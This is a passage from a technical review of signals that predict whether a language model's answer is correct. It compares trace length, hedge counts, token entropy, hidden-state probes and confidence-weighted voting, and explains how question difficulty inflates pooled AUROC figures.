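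Folktexts, one of the benchmarks in Devic and colleagues' study, comes a little closer to a subjective task. It asks a model to predict facts about people, such as their income, from other details in census data. Each question has a recorded answer, but people with the same details can have different incomes, so even perfect reasoning would sometimes be wrong. For the reasoning model OpenThinker2, trace length had an AUROC of 0.64 on Folktexts and 0.81 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Even if length reflects how difficult a question is for the model, it cannot predict which people will be exceptions. Folktexts still has factual answers, so it does not show what happens when annotators disagree about the answer.

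### Lengthening a trace without new information

Trace length may predict errors because models write more when they struggle. If so, padding a trace with irrelevant text should not make its answer less reliable. Braun and colleagues tested this on Gemma 4 with 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is. The model first answered with an empty trace. The researchers then filled the trace with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) and checked that the model's preferred answer stayed the same. A reliability estimate based on length would fall as the counting continued, even though nothing relevant had changed.

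The padding also distorted signals based on token probabilities. Scores that add up uncertainty over the trace rose, because each number added a little. Scores that average it fell, because the counting was more predictable than the rest of the trace.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares shorter and longer versions of the same reasoning plan. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, longer traces tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy. When the plan was the same, this link almost vanished for reasoning models, and the longer versions were only 0.5 percentage points less accurate on MATH-500. Some models without reasoning training were more accurate with longer versions on easier word problems, by about 8 points for Mistral-7B. Where length helped, the extra text more often contained checks of the work.

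Traces that lead to right answers also contain a lot of unnecessary text. Zhai and colleagues cut such traces short and forced the model to answer immediately. Across four models and two mathematics benchmarks, they could remove an average of 61% to 93% of the steps from the end and still get the right answer. They attribute the excess to training that rewards a correct final answer and doesn't penalize length. In their mathematical account of such training, another attempt can only raise the chance of success, so stopping early never helps. This is a simplification, since a real model that keeps reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

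Models differ in how much unnecessary text they write, so a length that is long for one model can be ordinary for another. In Zhai and colleagues' data, a trace of 2,900 words would be in the longest fifth for DeepSeek-R1 but only a little above the middle for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Anyone using a length threshold has to set it separately for each model.

Further training can change the relationship between trace length and correctness again. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models with rewards for longer or for shorter traces. When longer traces were rewarded, later increases in length tended to come with more repetitive, circular reasoning. When shorter traces were rewarded, Qwen3-4B's traces first got shorter with no loss of accuracy, but then grew again, mainly because its wrong answers were getting longer. A length threshold chosen before such training could therefore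 stop working.

### Hedges and self-corrections

Words like "maybe" and "wait" seem to signal doubt more directly than length does. Devic and colleagues call them forking tokens, because they tend to occur where the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For each benchmark, the researchers identified the 50 tokens with the highest average uncertainty and counted how often they appeared in each trace. For OpenThinker2, this count predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. Counting a single word, usually "maybe", gave 0.724. This last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best word for each benchmark after seeing how well each one predicted correctness.

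Long traces naturally contain more of these words. In the same study, the correlation between the count and length was typically above 0.8, so a useful test has to remove the effect of length. One way is to fit a straight line that predicts the number of hedges *h* from the length *ℓ*, and to use only the part the line does not predict:

$$r=h-(\alpha+\beta\ell).$$

One way to control for a trace's length is to subtract the number of hedges that is usual for that length. If traces of 1,000 words usually contain 20 hedges, one with 25 gets a score of 5. When Althoubi did this for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the AUROC of the hedge count fell from 0.81 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the number of hedges by the length instead gave an AUROC of 0.61. Althoubi concludes that hedge counts only measure length. The AUROC of 0.61 suggests that they may add some information, although hedges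 per word can also vary with length.

Other studies also find that little of the signal remains once length is taken into account. Braun and colleagues counted the distinct uncertainty words in each trace, sorted the traces into ten groups by length, and averaged the AUROCs computed within each group. The average was 0.52 for Gemma 4, 0.54 for Qwen3.5 and 0.59 for Magistral. When they subtracted the number of certainty words from the number of uncertainty words, the AUROC dropped to 0.42 for both Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, so confident wording was a slight sign of error in these two models.

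*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) accounts for the trace's length, the puzzle, and the model. On H-ARC, a set of visual grid puzzles, traces with right answers had 0.44 fewer hedges per 1,000 characters than traces with wrong ones. On a second problem set, Cortes, the difference was in the same direction but too uncertain to count as a finding. The density of self-corrections had no clear relationship with correctness on either set.

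Simple counts of hedges don't capture what the model does after expressing doubt. In the pens example, "maybe 12 packs?" is a hedge, but the model then checks the suggestion and rejects it. *SELFDOUBT* proposes comparing the number of hedges with the number of explicit checks, so that unresolved doubt counts for more than doubt the model has checked. It proposes this partly because trace length is inconsistent across models.

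### Common reasoning behaviours

Counting words can miss a correction that uses none of the expected phrases. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, instead had GPT-4o read 15,282 traces and mark whether each of nine behaviours was present. The traces came from 15 fairly small models, some of which also handled images, on six benchmarks of mathematics, logic, visual puzzles and academic knowledge. For each behaviour *b*, the researchers calculated

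$$\text{Lift}(b)=\Pr(\text{right}\mid b\text{ present})-\Pr(\text{right}\mid b\text{ absent}).$$

Lift shows only an association. A behaviour can be common in traces with right answers because the model was already likely to answer correctly. The researchers therefore also ran a within-question evaluation. They sampled eight traces from Qwen3-4B for each of 250 MATH-500 problems and, within each problem, compared traces with and without each behaviour.

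| Behaviour | Share of traces, reasoning models | Share of traces, other models | Lift, text-only models (points) | Same-question difference, Qwen3-4B reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12 | +27 |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1 | +5 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −14 | +1 |

Reasoning models correct themselves, consider alternatives and acknowledge uncertainty much more often than other models, but only self-correction is a clear sign of a right answer. Considering alternatives barely predicts correctness. Acknowledging uncertainty is associated with wrong answers when all the questions are pooled, but not when Qwen3-4B answers the same question repeatedly, probably because hard questions lead to both expressed uncertainty and errors.

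Difficulty may also hide some of the value of self-correction. A model mostly corrects itself on questions where it has made a mistake, and those questions tend to be hard. Among attempts at the same question, those that include a correction are more likely to succeed. This does not fit easily with the null result on H-ARC and Cortes, which also compared traces on the same problems. But the two studies used different models, problems and measures of correction. One asked GPT-4o whether a correction had taken place, and the other measured how densely corrections appeared in the text.

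Among the text-only models, confidence calibration was one of the behaviours with the highest lift. Nyandwi and colleagues use the term to mean that the certainty expressed in a trace fits the strength of its reasoning. Traces with this behaviour were right 99.6% of the time, and traces without it 20% of the time. These figures may be inflated because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it judged the trace. A judge that knows an answer is wrong can easily label a confident argument overconfident. Three other judge models and a manual check agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's labels, but they may all share the same bias. A system predicting whether a new answer is right would also have no answer key to give the judge.

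### Repetition and the shape of the trace

Repetition can be measured as the share of five-word sequences that have already appeared in the trace. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* found more of it in wrong traces on the Cortes problems, again after accounting for length, but no clear difference on H-ARC. Right traces had more varied vocabulary than wrong ones on Cortes but slightly less varied vocabulary on H-ARC, measured as the number of different words divided by the total. A threshold set on one kind of puzzle could therefore give wrong predictions on another.

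Extreme repetition is easier to interpret, because a model that repeats itself until it runs out of tokens never gives a usable answer. *Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that did this on a coding task, repeating that "perhaps the code is correct."

Fang and colleagues mainly wanted to map how the parts of a trace relate to one another. Their method splits the trace into segments, using words such as "wait" and "alternatively" as clues. A language model then goes through the segments in order and builds a tree by attaching each one to an earlier segment that it continues, contrasts with or rephrases. A model that works straight through a problem produces a long chain, while one that keeps starting again produces many branches near the root.

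The researchers described each tree with numbers such as its depth, its number of segments and how often it branches. They added features of the text, including its length and signs of backtracking, and the share of segments used for activities like fixing bugs or simulating code execution. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict whether the trace led to a correct program or output. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on three kinds of coding task: predicting a program's output, filling in missing code, and translating code into another language. The researchers trained the classifier only on single tasks but also tested it on harder ones that chained two or three programs together.

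The classifier correctly labelled up to 89% of traces, but how impressive this is depends on how often the models answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 solved 94% of the single output-prediction tasks, so a classifier that labelled every one of those traces correct would score 94%. On the harder code-filling tasks, where DeepSeek-R1 solved about 17%, labelling every trace incorrect would score about 83%. AUROC would avoid this problem because it does not depend on the share of right answers. The features also include the number of tokens, so the 89% figure does not show how much the shape of the tree improves prediction beyond length alone.

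## Signals in token probabilities, hidden states and agreement among sampled answers

The text of a trace shows which token the model wrote at each step, but not how likely it was to write a different one. In the pens example, a model could write "13" with a probability of 0.99 or 0.4, and the trace would look the same. Token probabilities show this difference directly, and the model computes them from its hidden states. Repeated sampling partly reveals the difference too, because a model that gave "13" a probability of 0.4 will often write something else when it runs again.

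### Uncertainty about the next token

The average token probability counts only the tokens that the model wrote. Entropy also takes account of the alternatives. If the model gives probability *p*ⱼ to token *j* in a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the entropy at that step is

$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{V}p_j\log p_j.$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when every token is equally likely. Kang, Zhao and Song, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, propose a related measure. Self-certainty is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the probabilities become less equal:

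$$\mathrm{SC}=-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log(V\,p_j).$$

To score a whole text, researchers average either measure over its tokens. Suppose a model's entire vocabulary is "12", "13" and "14", and it writes a text of three tokens. With natural logarithms, the measures are:

| Token written | Probabilities of the three options | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0 |
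| Second | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Third | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Average | | 0.82 | 0.48 |

The model is least certain at the first token by both measures, but they rank the other two tokens differently. Entropy shows more certainty at the second token, where the most probable option has a larger lead. Self-certainty is higher at the third because its formula gives every option equal weight, and one option there has a probability of only 0.01. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of which make no sense at any given point, so self-certainty mostly reflects how low the model sets the probabilities of those tokens.

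Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty by having Llama-3.1-8B answer each question in the MATH benchmark 64 times. Accuracy was 49% when they took the first usable answer, 52% when they chose the response with the highest average log-probability, and 57% when they chose the one with the highest self-certainty. A simple majority vote did better, at 63%.

### Uncertainty along the trace

The uncertainty curves in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* preserve the order of the tokens, which an average discards. The researchers computed three measures at every token: entropy; *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the token the model picked, which is highest when *p* is 0.5; and an estimate of how much *p* would change if the model's weights were slightly different. They computed each measure once for the next token and once for the answer the model eventually gave, which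 produced six curves per trace.

They then reduced each curve to five numbers: its average over the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. The resulting 30 numbers form the trace's uncertainty profile. A logistic regression learned from traces marked right or wrong how to turn a profile into a prediction. The test covered five small models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and on ProntoQA, a set of short logic puzzles. The researchers left out traces that never reached an answer. The AUROCs were:

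| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, self-certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The profiles predicted correctness fairly well on GSM8K for every model, but on ProntoQA they were close to chance for two of the five. Unlike self-certainty, the profile method learns from marked answers, yet it did no better than self-certainty for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K. Most of the profile may also be unnecessary, since regressions that used only one of its six curves reached AUROCs of up to 0.78.

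Uncertainty was generally higher throughout wrong traces and usually fell less as they went on. The paper's abstract and detailed analysis agree on this difference in slope, but its discussion section reverses it. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty followed a straight line more closely in right traces than in wrong ones, but in the reasoning models the opposite was true, so a classifier trained on one kind of model could misjudge traces from the other.

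Wrong traces showed higher uncertainty, with one notable exception. Small changes to the weights would have changed the model's probability for its final answer less when that answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that these wrong answers are close to things the model saw in training. A model's probability for a wrong answer may therefore be stable even when its reasoning steps are uncertain.

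Using only the first 300 tokens of a trace gave an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K, so a system might be able to abandon a bad trace early. But GSM8K problems are simple and their solutions are short, so 300 tokens may cover most of a trace for some of these models.

Measuring uncertainty only at the answer seems to work less well than tracking it along the trace. Althoubi found that, for a single model, the AUROC of answer-token entropy ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks. In a formula that combined six signals, a high answer-token probability counted towards Qwen3-8B's answer being right when its reasoning mode was off, and against it when the mode was on. Althoubi's explanation is that a long trace settles the answer before the model writes it, so the probability mainly reflects how firmly the trace committed to that answer. But each signal's weight in the formula depends on the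 other five, so the reversal does not prove that high probability on its own goes with errors. For Qwen3-32B, the weight on answer-token probability was negative in both modes.

### Probes and chain-of-embedding

Each layer produces one hidden state per token, often several thousand numbers long. To build a probe for correctness, a researcher has the model answer a large set of questions and marks each answer right or wrong. For every answer she saves one hidden state **h**, such as the state of a middle layer at the last token. A training algorithm then chooses a weight for each number in the list, plus a constant *b*, so that

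$$\hat{P}(\text{right})=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

comes out near 1 for right answers and near 0 for wrong ones. Finally she tests the probe on questions that played no part in the training. If hidden states had only two numbers, a probe with weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −1 would turn the state (1.2, −0.5) into 2.4 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.9. The function σ converts this into a predicted probability of 0.71. Even a probe that does well on new questions may be reading how hard each question is, and not whether the answer is right.

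Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, wanted a score that, unlike a probe, needs no marked answers. For each layer, they average the hidden states over all the tokens of a response. This gives one point per layer, from **h**₀ at the input to **h**_L at the top, and the sequence of points is the chain of embeddings. They measure the distance *M* and the angle *A* between each pair of neighbouring points, and compare both with the distance and angle between the two ends of the chain:

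$$\text{CoE-R}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(\mathbf{h}_l,\mathbf{h}_{l+1})}{M(\mathbf{h}_0,\mathbf{h}_L)}-\frac{A(\mathbf{h}_l,\mathbf{h}_{l+1})}{A(\mathbf{h}_0,\mathbf{h}_L)}\right).$$

The score is high when the chain takes a long detour between its ends with only small changes of angle. For example, a chain of three points in a plane that runs from (1, 0) through (2, 2) to (0, 2) has a score of 0.45. Moving the middle point to (0.5, 0.5) keeps the angles the same but shortens the detour, and the score drops to 0.01.

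Wang and colleagues chose this form because right answers from Qwen2-7B had longer detours and smaller angles than wrong ones. They tested it on seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using six datasets of mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and reading comprehension. In mathematics the average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.66 for entropy, the best of the existing methods they tried. But individual models ranged from 0.84 for Qwen2-72B down to 0.38 for Qwen1.5-7B, where wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. A second version, which combines distance and angle differently, had an AUROC of 0.77 on that model.

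### Movement of hidden states along the trace

Averaging over tokens also hides whatever changes between the start of a trace and its end. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, therefore compare hidden states token by token. For token *t* and layer *l*, they measure how far the hidden state has moved since the previous token, and how far it has moved since the layer below:

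$$\Delta^{\text{time}}_{t,l}=\lVert \mathbf{h}_t^{l}-\mathbf{h}_{t-1}^{l}\rVert,\qquad \Delta^{\text{layer}}_{t,l}=\lVert \mathbf{h}_t^{l}-\mathbf{h}_t^{l-1}\rVert.$$

Their score, StALT, is the average movement from token to token, with more weight on layers that change the hidden state a lot. The weight *W* of each layer and the weighted movement *m* at token *t* are

$$W_{t,l}=\frac{\exp(\Delta^{\text{layer}}_{t,l})}{\sum_k\exp(\Delta^{\text{layer}}_{t,k})},\qquad m_t=\sum_l W_{t,l}\,\Delta^{\text{time}}_{t,l},$$

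and StALT is the average of *m*ₜ over every token after the first.

In practice, nearly all the weight for each token falls on one layer. Putting all of it on the layer with the largest change gave almost the same AUROCs on MATH-500.

The researchers tested StALT on five reasoning models and two others, and compared it with several signals that don't need marked answers. They split MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, into science subjects and others such as law, history and philosophy. The AUROCs for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

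| Benchmark | StALT | Trace length | Entropy | Chain-of-embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| MATH-500 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| MMLU-Pro, science | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

StALT works well for this model, but counting tokens works almost as well and requires no access to hidden states. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, trace length did better than StALT on all five benchmarks, by 0.03 on MATH-500 and by 0.20 on the science part of MMLU-Pro. StALT does carry some information that length doesn't, because in a separate check with Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 it still predicted correctness among traces of similar length. Length also had an AUROC of 0.83 on GSM8K, higher than any the uncertainty profiles reached there, although the models were different.

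The chain-of-embedding results are more troubling, because an AUROC of 0.29 means that the wrong answer had the higher score in 71% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Wang and colleagues assumed that right answers take longer detours, but the opposite held for Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Their assumption still held on MATH-500 for Llama-3.1-8B and for SmolLM3-3B, another reasoning model, so whether a model reasons before answering does not fully explain the reversal.

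Most of StALT's predictive power comes from the trace rather than the text of the final answer. On MATH-500, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.75 with only the trace tokens and 0.57 with only the answer. The first quarter of the tokens alone gave 0.69.

Furuya and Tanimura interpret StALT as a sign of internal reasoning, which would explain why it is weaker on subjects that depend on factual recall. Their experiments only partly support this interpretation. Switching on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode raised its average StALT on mathematical problems but lowered it on GPQA-Diamond, although accuracy rose on both. Training the model on worked solutions made it slightly more accurate on those same problems while its StALT steadily fell. A threshold set before this training would therefore have flagged more and more of the model's answers as it improved. The weaker results for law and philosophy are weak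 evidence about subjective tasks, because those questions also have an answer key.

Scores like StALT summarise how much hidden states move, but not what the movement means. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, looked for directions in the hidden states that correspond to concepts such as honesty or confidence. They had other models write 1,000 short stories that expressed a concept and 1,000 that expressed its opposite. Subtracting the average hidden state of the second set from that of the first gives a direction for the concept. The angle between this direction and a new hidden state indicates how strongly the concept is present. This is a kind of probe, but its training labels record whether a story expresses the concept or its opposite, so researchers don't have to mark any answers as right or wrong.

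The researchers built 1,036 such directions and applied them to Qwen3-8B's traces on 198 GPQA-Diamond questions and 500 MATH-500 problems. On two directions related to uncertainty, traces that led to right answers and those that led to wrong ones started at similar levels. The traces with right answers then scored as less uncertain and moved sharply towards confidence near the end, while the others kept scoring as uncertain. Traces with right answers also scored higher on keeping track of intermediate results and lower on admitting ignorance.

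Scherbakov and colleagues report differences between averages and give no AUROC, so it is unclear how well the late turn would identify a single wrong trace. The comparison also pools easy and hard questions. If the model rarely becomes confident on hard questions, even when it answers them correctly, difficulty could explain much of the gap.

### Voting over sampled answers

Self-consistency, the usual name for majority voting over sampled reasoning paths, is based on the idea that correct paths should lead to the same answer, while incorrect paths should lead to different ones because there are many ways to get a problem wrong.

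Suppose a weak model answers the pens question ten times. Four runs give 13. Five runs forget the last six pens and give 12, and one run gives 15. The majority vote picks 12, which is wrong. Confidence scores might help here. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, call their method CISC, for confidence-informed self-consistency. In its best version, the model rates each of its own responses as 0 or 1, and the probability it gives to "1" serves as the response's confidence *c*. Response *i* then gets a vote of size

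$$w_i=\frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(c_j/T)},$$

where the constant *T* controls how much confidence matters. If the model is more confident in the runs that counted the last six pens, and *T* is 0.5, the result changes:

| Answer | Runs | Confidence in each run | Share of plain vote | Share of weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 13 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

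The answer 13 wins the weighted vote. With a *T* of 10, the votes would have almost equal weight and 12 would win again, so Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned *T* for each model on a tenth of the data.

They tested CISC on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, using GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and a collection of varied reasoning puzzles. On average, ten samples with confidence-weighted votes were as accurate as 18.6 samples with plain votes, which is 46% fewer samples. When both methods used ten samples, CISC was only about 1% more accurate. Plain voting needs many more samples to close that small gap because extra samples add little once the vote has settled. The confidence scores were modestly good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each for the same question, the right answer had the higher score 62% of the time.

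Kang and colleagues got a similarly small improvement by weighting each response's vote by its self-certainty rank. With 64 samples on MATH, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 64.1%.

Althoubi found no reliable gain. Using the same samples as for trace length, the study compared seven ways of weighting votes with a plain majority, separately for each model and benchmark. Weighting was not significantly better in any of the 280 combinations after correction for the number of tests. This does not refute the CISC results, because the benchmarks had between 83 and 500 problems each, too few for a single comparison to detect a gain of about 1%. Weighting made no difference in 98.5% of cases, and in the rest the weighted vote was right 56% of the time, which is consistent with a very small benefit. Also, half of Althoubi's models were reasoning models, while Taubenfeld and colleagues tested none.

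### When a model repeats its mistakes

In the pens example, plain voting fails because five of the six wrong runs make the same mistake. If the wrong runs had given 10, 11, 12, 12, 14 and 15, the four votes for 13 would have been enough to win, even though the model would still be right only 40% of the time. Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same question are identical. If *n* samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the particular wrong answer *a*,

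$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The index is 20/30, or 0.67, for the original six wrong answers and 2/30, or 0.07, for the scattered ones.

To find out whether reasoning affects the index, Althoubi used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off. The weights, the prompt and the sampling settings stayed the same, so any difference must come from the mode itself. The average collision index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons:

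| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

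The multiple-choice figures are higher partly because there are fewer possible wrong answers. A model that chose at random among the three wrong options on GPQA-Diamond would score 0.33. But the number of options is the same in both modes, so it cannot explain the increase between them.

The index could be higher with reasoning because the two modes make mistakes on different problems. With reasoning on, the models make fewer errors, and those that remain tend to be on harder problems, where a single tempting wrong answer may be common. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. Reasoning still raised the index in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. Some of these used as few as 12 problems, and all involved the same two models, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single difference. Four reasoning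 models also had a higher index on MATH-500 than four models answering without reasoning, but the two Qwen3 models were in both groups, with reasoning on in one and off in the other.

Even so, voting does not help reasoning models much less overall, because they are wrong less often. When the Qwen3 models reasoned, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of single-sample errors, whether or not the models reasoned. Voting may still help reasoning models less on problems where only a minority of samples are right. On those problems, it found the right answer 10% of the time for reasoning models and 14% for the others, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

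Agreement among sampled answers predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning, but it was still a strong predictor. On MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.956 to 0.939 for Qwen3-32B. On the other four benchmarks together, it fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.893 to 0.830 for Qwen3-32B.

These averages hide the questions on which agreement fails completely. If all ten runs had answered 12, the wrong answer would have had the highest possible agreement score, above many right answers to other questions. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which a detector based on the variety of sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46 for errors that the model repeated in all fifteen. Taking more samples would not help with these repeated errors, because the new samples would mostly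 give the same answer.

### Access, cost and new tasks

Entropy and self-certainty require more access than a plain average of token probabilities. Both formulas cover the whole vocabulary, so an interface that returns only the few most likely tokens at each step can only approximate them. Chain-of-embedding and StALT require access to the weights, as probes do. Measuring agreement requires the least access, but it takes many tokens when the model reasons. The two Qwen3 models wrote about 6,300 tokens per problem with reasoning on, so eight samples came to roughly 50,000.

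How well a signal carries over to a new task depends partly on whether it must first be trained on marked answers. For six of Althoubi's eight models, a probe trained on MATH-500 had a lower AUROC on the four other benchmarks than on MATH-500. Agreement among sampled answers, which needs no training, also dropped for seven of the eight, so some of the probe's drop may be because correctness is harder to predict on those benchmarks. A formula fitted on MATH-500 to combine six signals did no better than agreement alone on the other benchmarks.

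Thresholds carry over from one model to another less well than rankings do. When Althoubi fitted the combined formula on one family of models and applied it to another, the AUROC was usually above 0.8. But a formula fitted on Google's Gemma 3 models and applied to Olmo 3, a family of open reasoning models, had a calibration error of 0.34, compared with 0.10 for one fitted on Olmo 3. A system that answers only when the formula gives a probability above 90% could therefore make far more errors than intended after a change of model.

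| Signal | Marked answers needed to build it | Main difficulty on new models or tasks | Number without an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, self-certainty | No | Strength varies widely between benchmarks | For any text |
| Uncertainty profile, correctness probe | Yes | Learned patterns may not fit | Only after training on another task |
| Chain-of-embedding, StALT | No | Direction or strength changes between models | For any text |
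| Agreement | No | Repeated mistakes look like certainty | If someone can match the answers |

Most of these signals can be computed without an answer key. Entropy, self-certainty, chain-of-embedding and StALT can be computed for any text the model generates, including a poem. Agreement works for verdicts such as "hateful" and "not hateful", but ten sampled poems will all be different, and even short answers can differ because several are right. A probe trained on mathematics will return a value between 0 and 1 for any hidden state, even one from a poem.

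Such a number describes the model's behaviour. If eight of ten runs call the refugee comment hateful, the score of 0.8 measures how consistently the model reaches that verdict. It may match the share of people who agree, but no human judgement enters the calculation. Kang and colleagues showed that self-certainty can be useful where voting is impossible. On a set of programming tasks, choosing the most self-certain of 64 programs raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 18% to 22%. They could establish this only because software tests showed which programs worked. Likewise, researchers needed the answer keys of GSM8K and MATH-500 to discover that high chain-of-embedding scores go with wrong answers in Qwen3-8B. If the task had been writing poems, which have no answer key, the same scores would have looked like a sign of quality.

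## Whether a signal tracks the question, the reasoning path or the model's own belief

A signal that predicts correctness on GSM8K or MATH-500 may be detecting easy questions, good reasoning, or the model's endorsement of its own answer, right or wrong. These are hard to tell apart on most benchmark questions, because models tend to reason well on easy questions, answer them correctly and endorse their answers. They could easily diverge on a poem or an offensive comment, so anyone using a signal for such tasks first needs to know which one it detects.

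### What a pooled test hides

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show how misleading a pooled test can be. A model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A signal gives every answer to the easy question a score of 1 and every answer to the hard one a score of 0.

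The ten right answers and ten wrong ones make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the right answer comes from the easy question and the wrong one from the hard question, so the right answer scores higher. In another 18, both answers come from the same question and tie. In the last pair, the right answer comes from the hard question and scores lower. If ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.90, although the signal only shows which question was asked. Within each question, all the answers tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

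Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula. If *λ* is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

In the example, *λ* is 0.18, the within-question AUROC is 0.5 and the between-question AUROC is 81/82. If a study collects only one answer per question, *λ* is zero and the within-question term disappears. Such a study cannot show that the signal would pick the better of two answers to the same question, however high the AUROC is.

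Earlier studies reported that probes on hidden states predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, sometimes after only four tokens. Bulut reconstructed the closest of these results as far as public data allowed and found that, after four tokens, the pooled AUROC was 0.849 but the within-question AUROC was 0.496. On 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty that ignored the traces reached 0.873.

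Probes can predict success before a reasoning path exists. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the hidden state after the model had processed the question but before it wrote anything. Probes trained on trivia questions also predicted success on other knowledge datasets. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a program would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Prediction from the question alone may get harder when the model then reasons at length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe reached only 0.64 for gpt-oss-20b on its highest reasoning setting, though a more flexible probe reached 0.76.

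A signal that detects easy questions could still help decide which comments to send to a human moderator, if the comments that are easy for the model are also the ones people agree about. It cannot help choose between "hateful" and "not hateful" for a single comment.

### Holding the question fixed

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, measured how much of a probe's success depends on the question. Four open models with 4 or 8 billion parameters each wrote 32 reasoning paths for every question. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and one task in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which asks for the order of three objects given a few clues. The researchers trained a probe on the hidden states of four tokens about 15% of the way along each path. They tested it first on pooled answers to new questions. They then computed a separate AUROC for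 each question that had both right and wrong answers, and averaged the results. The averages over the four models were:

| Benchmark | Across-question AUROC | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| BBH | 0.72 | 0.52 |

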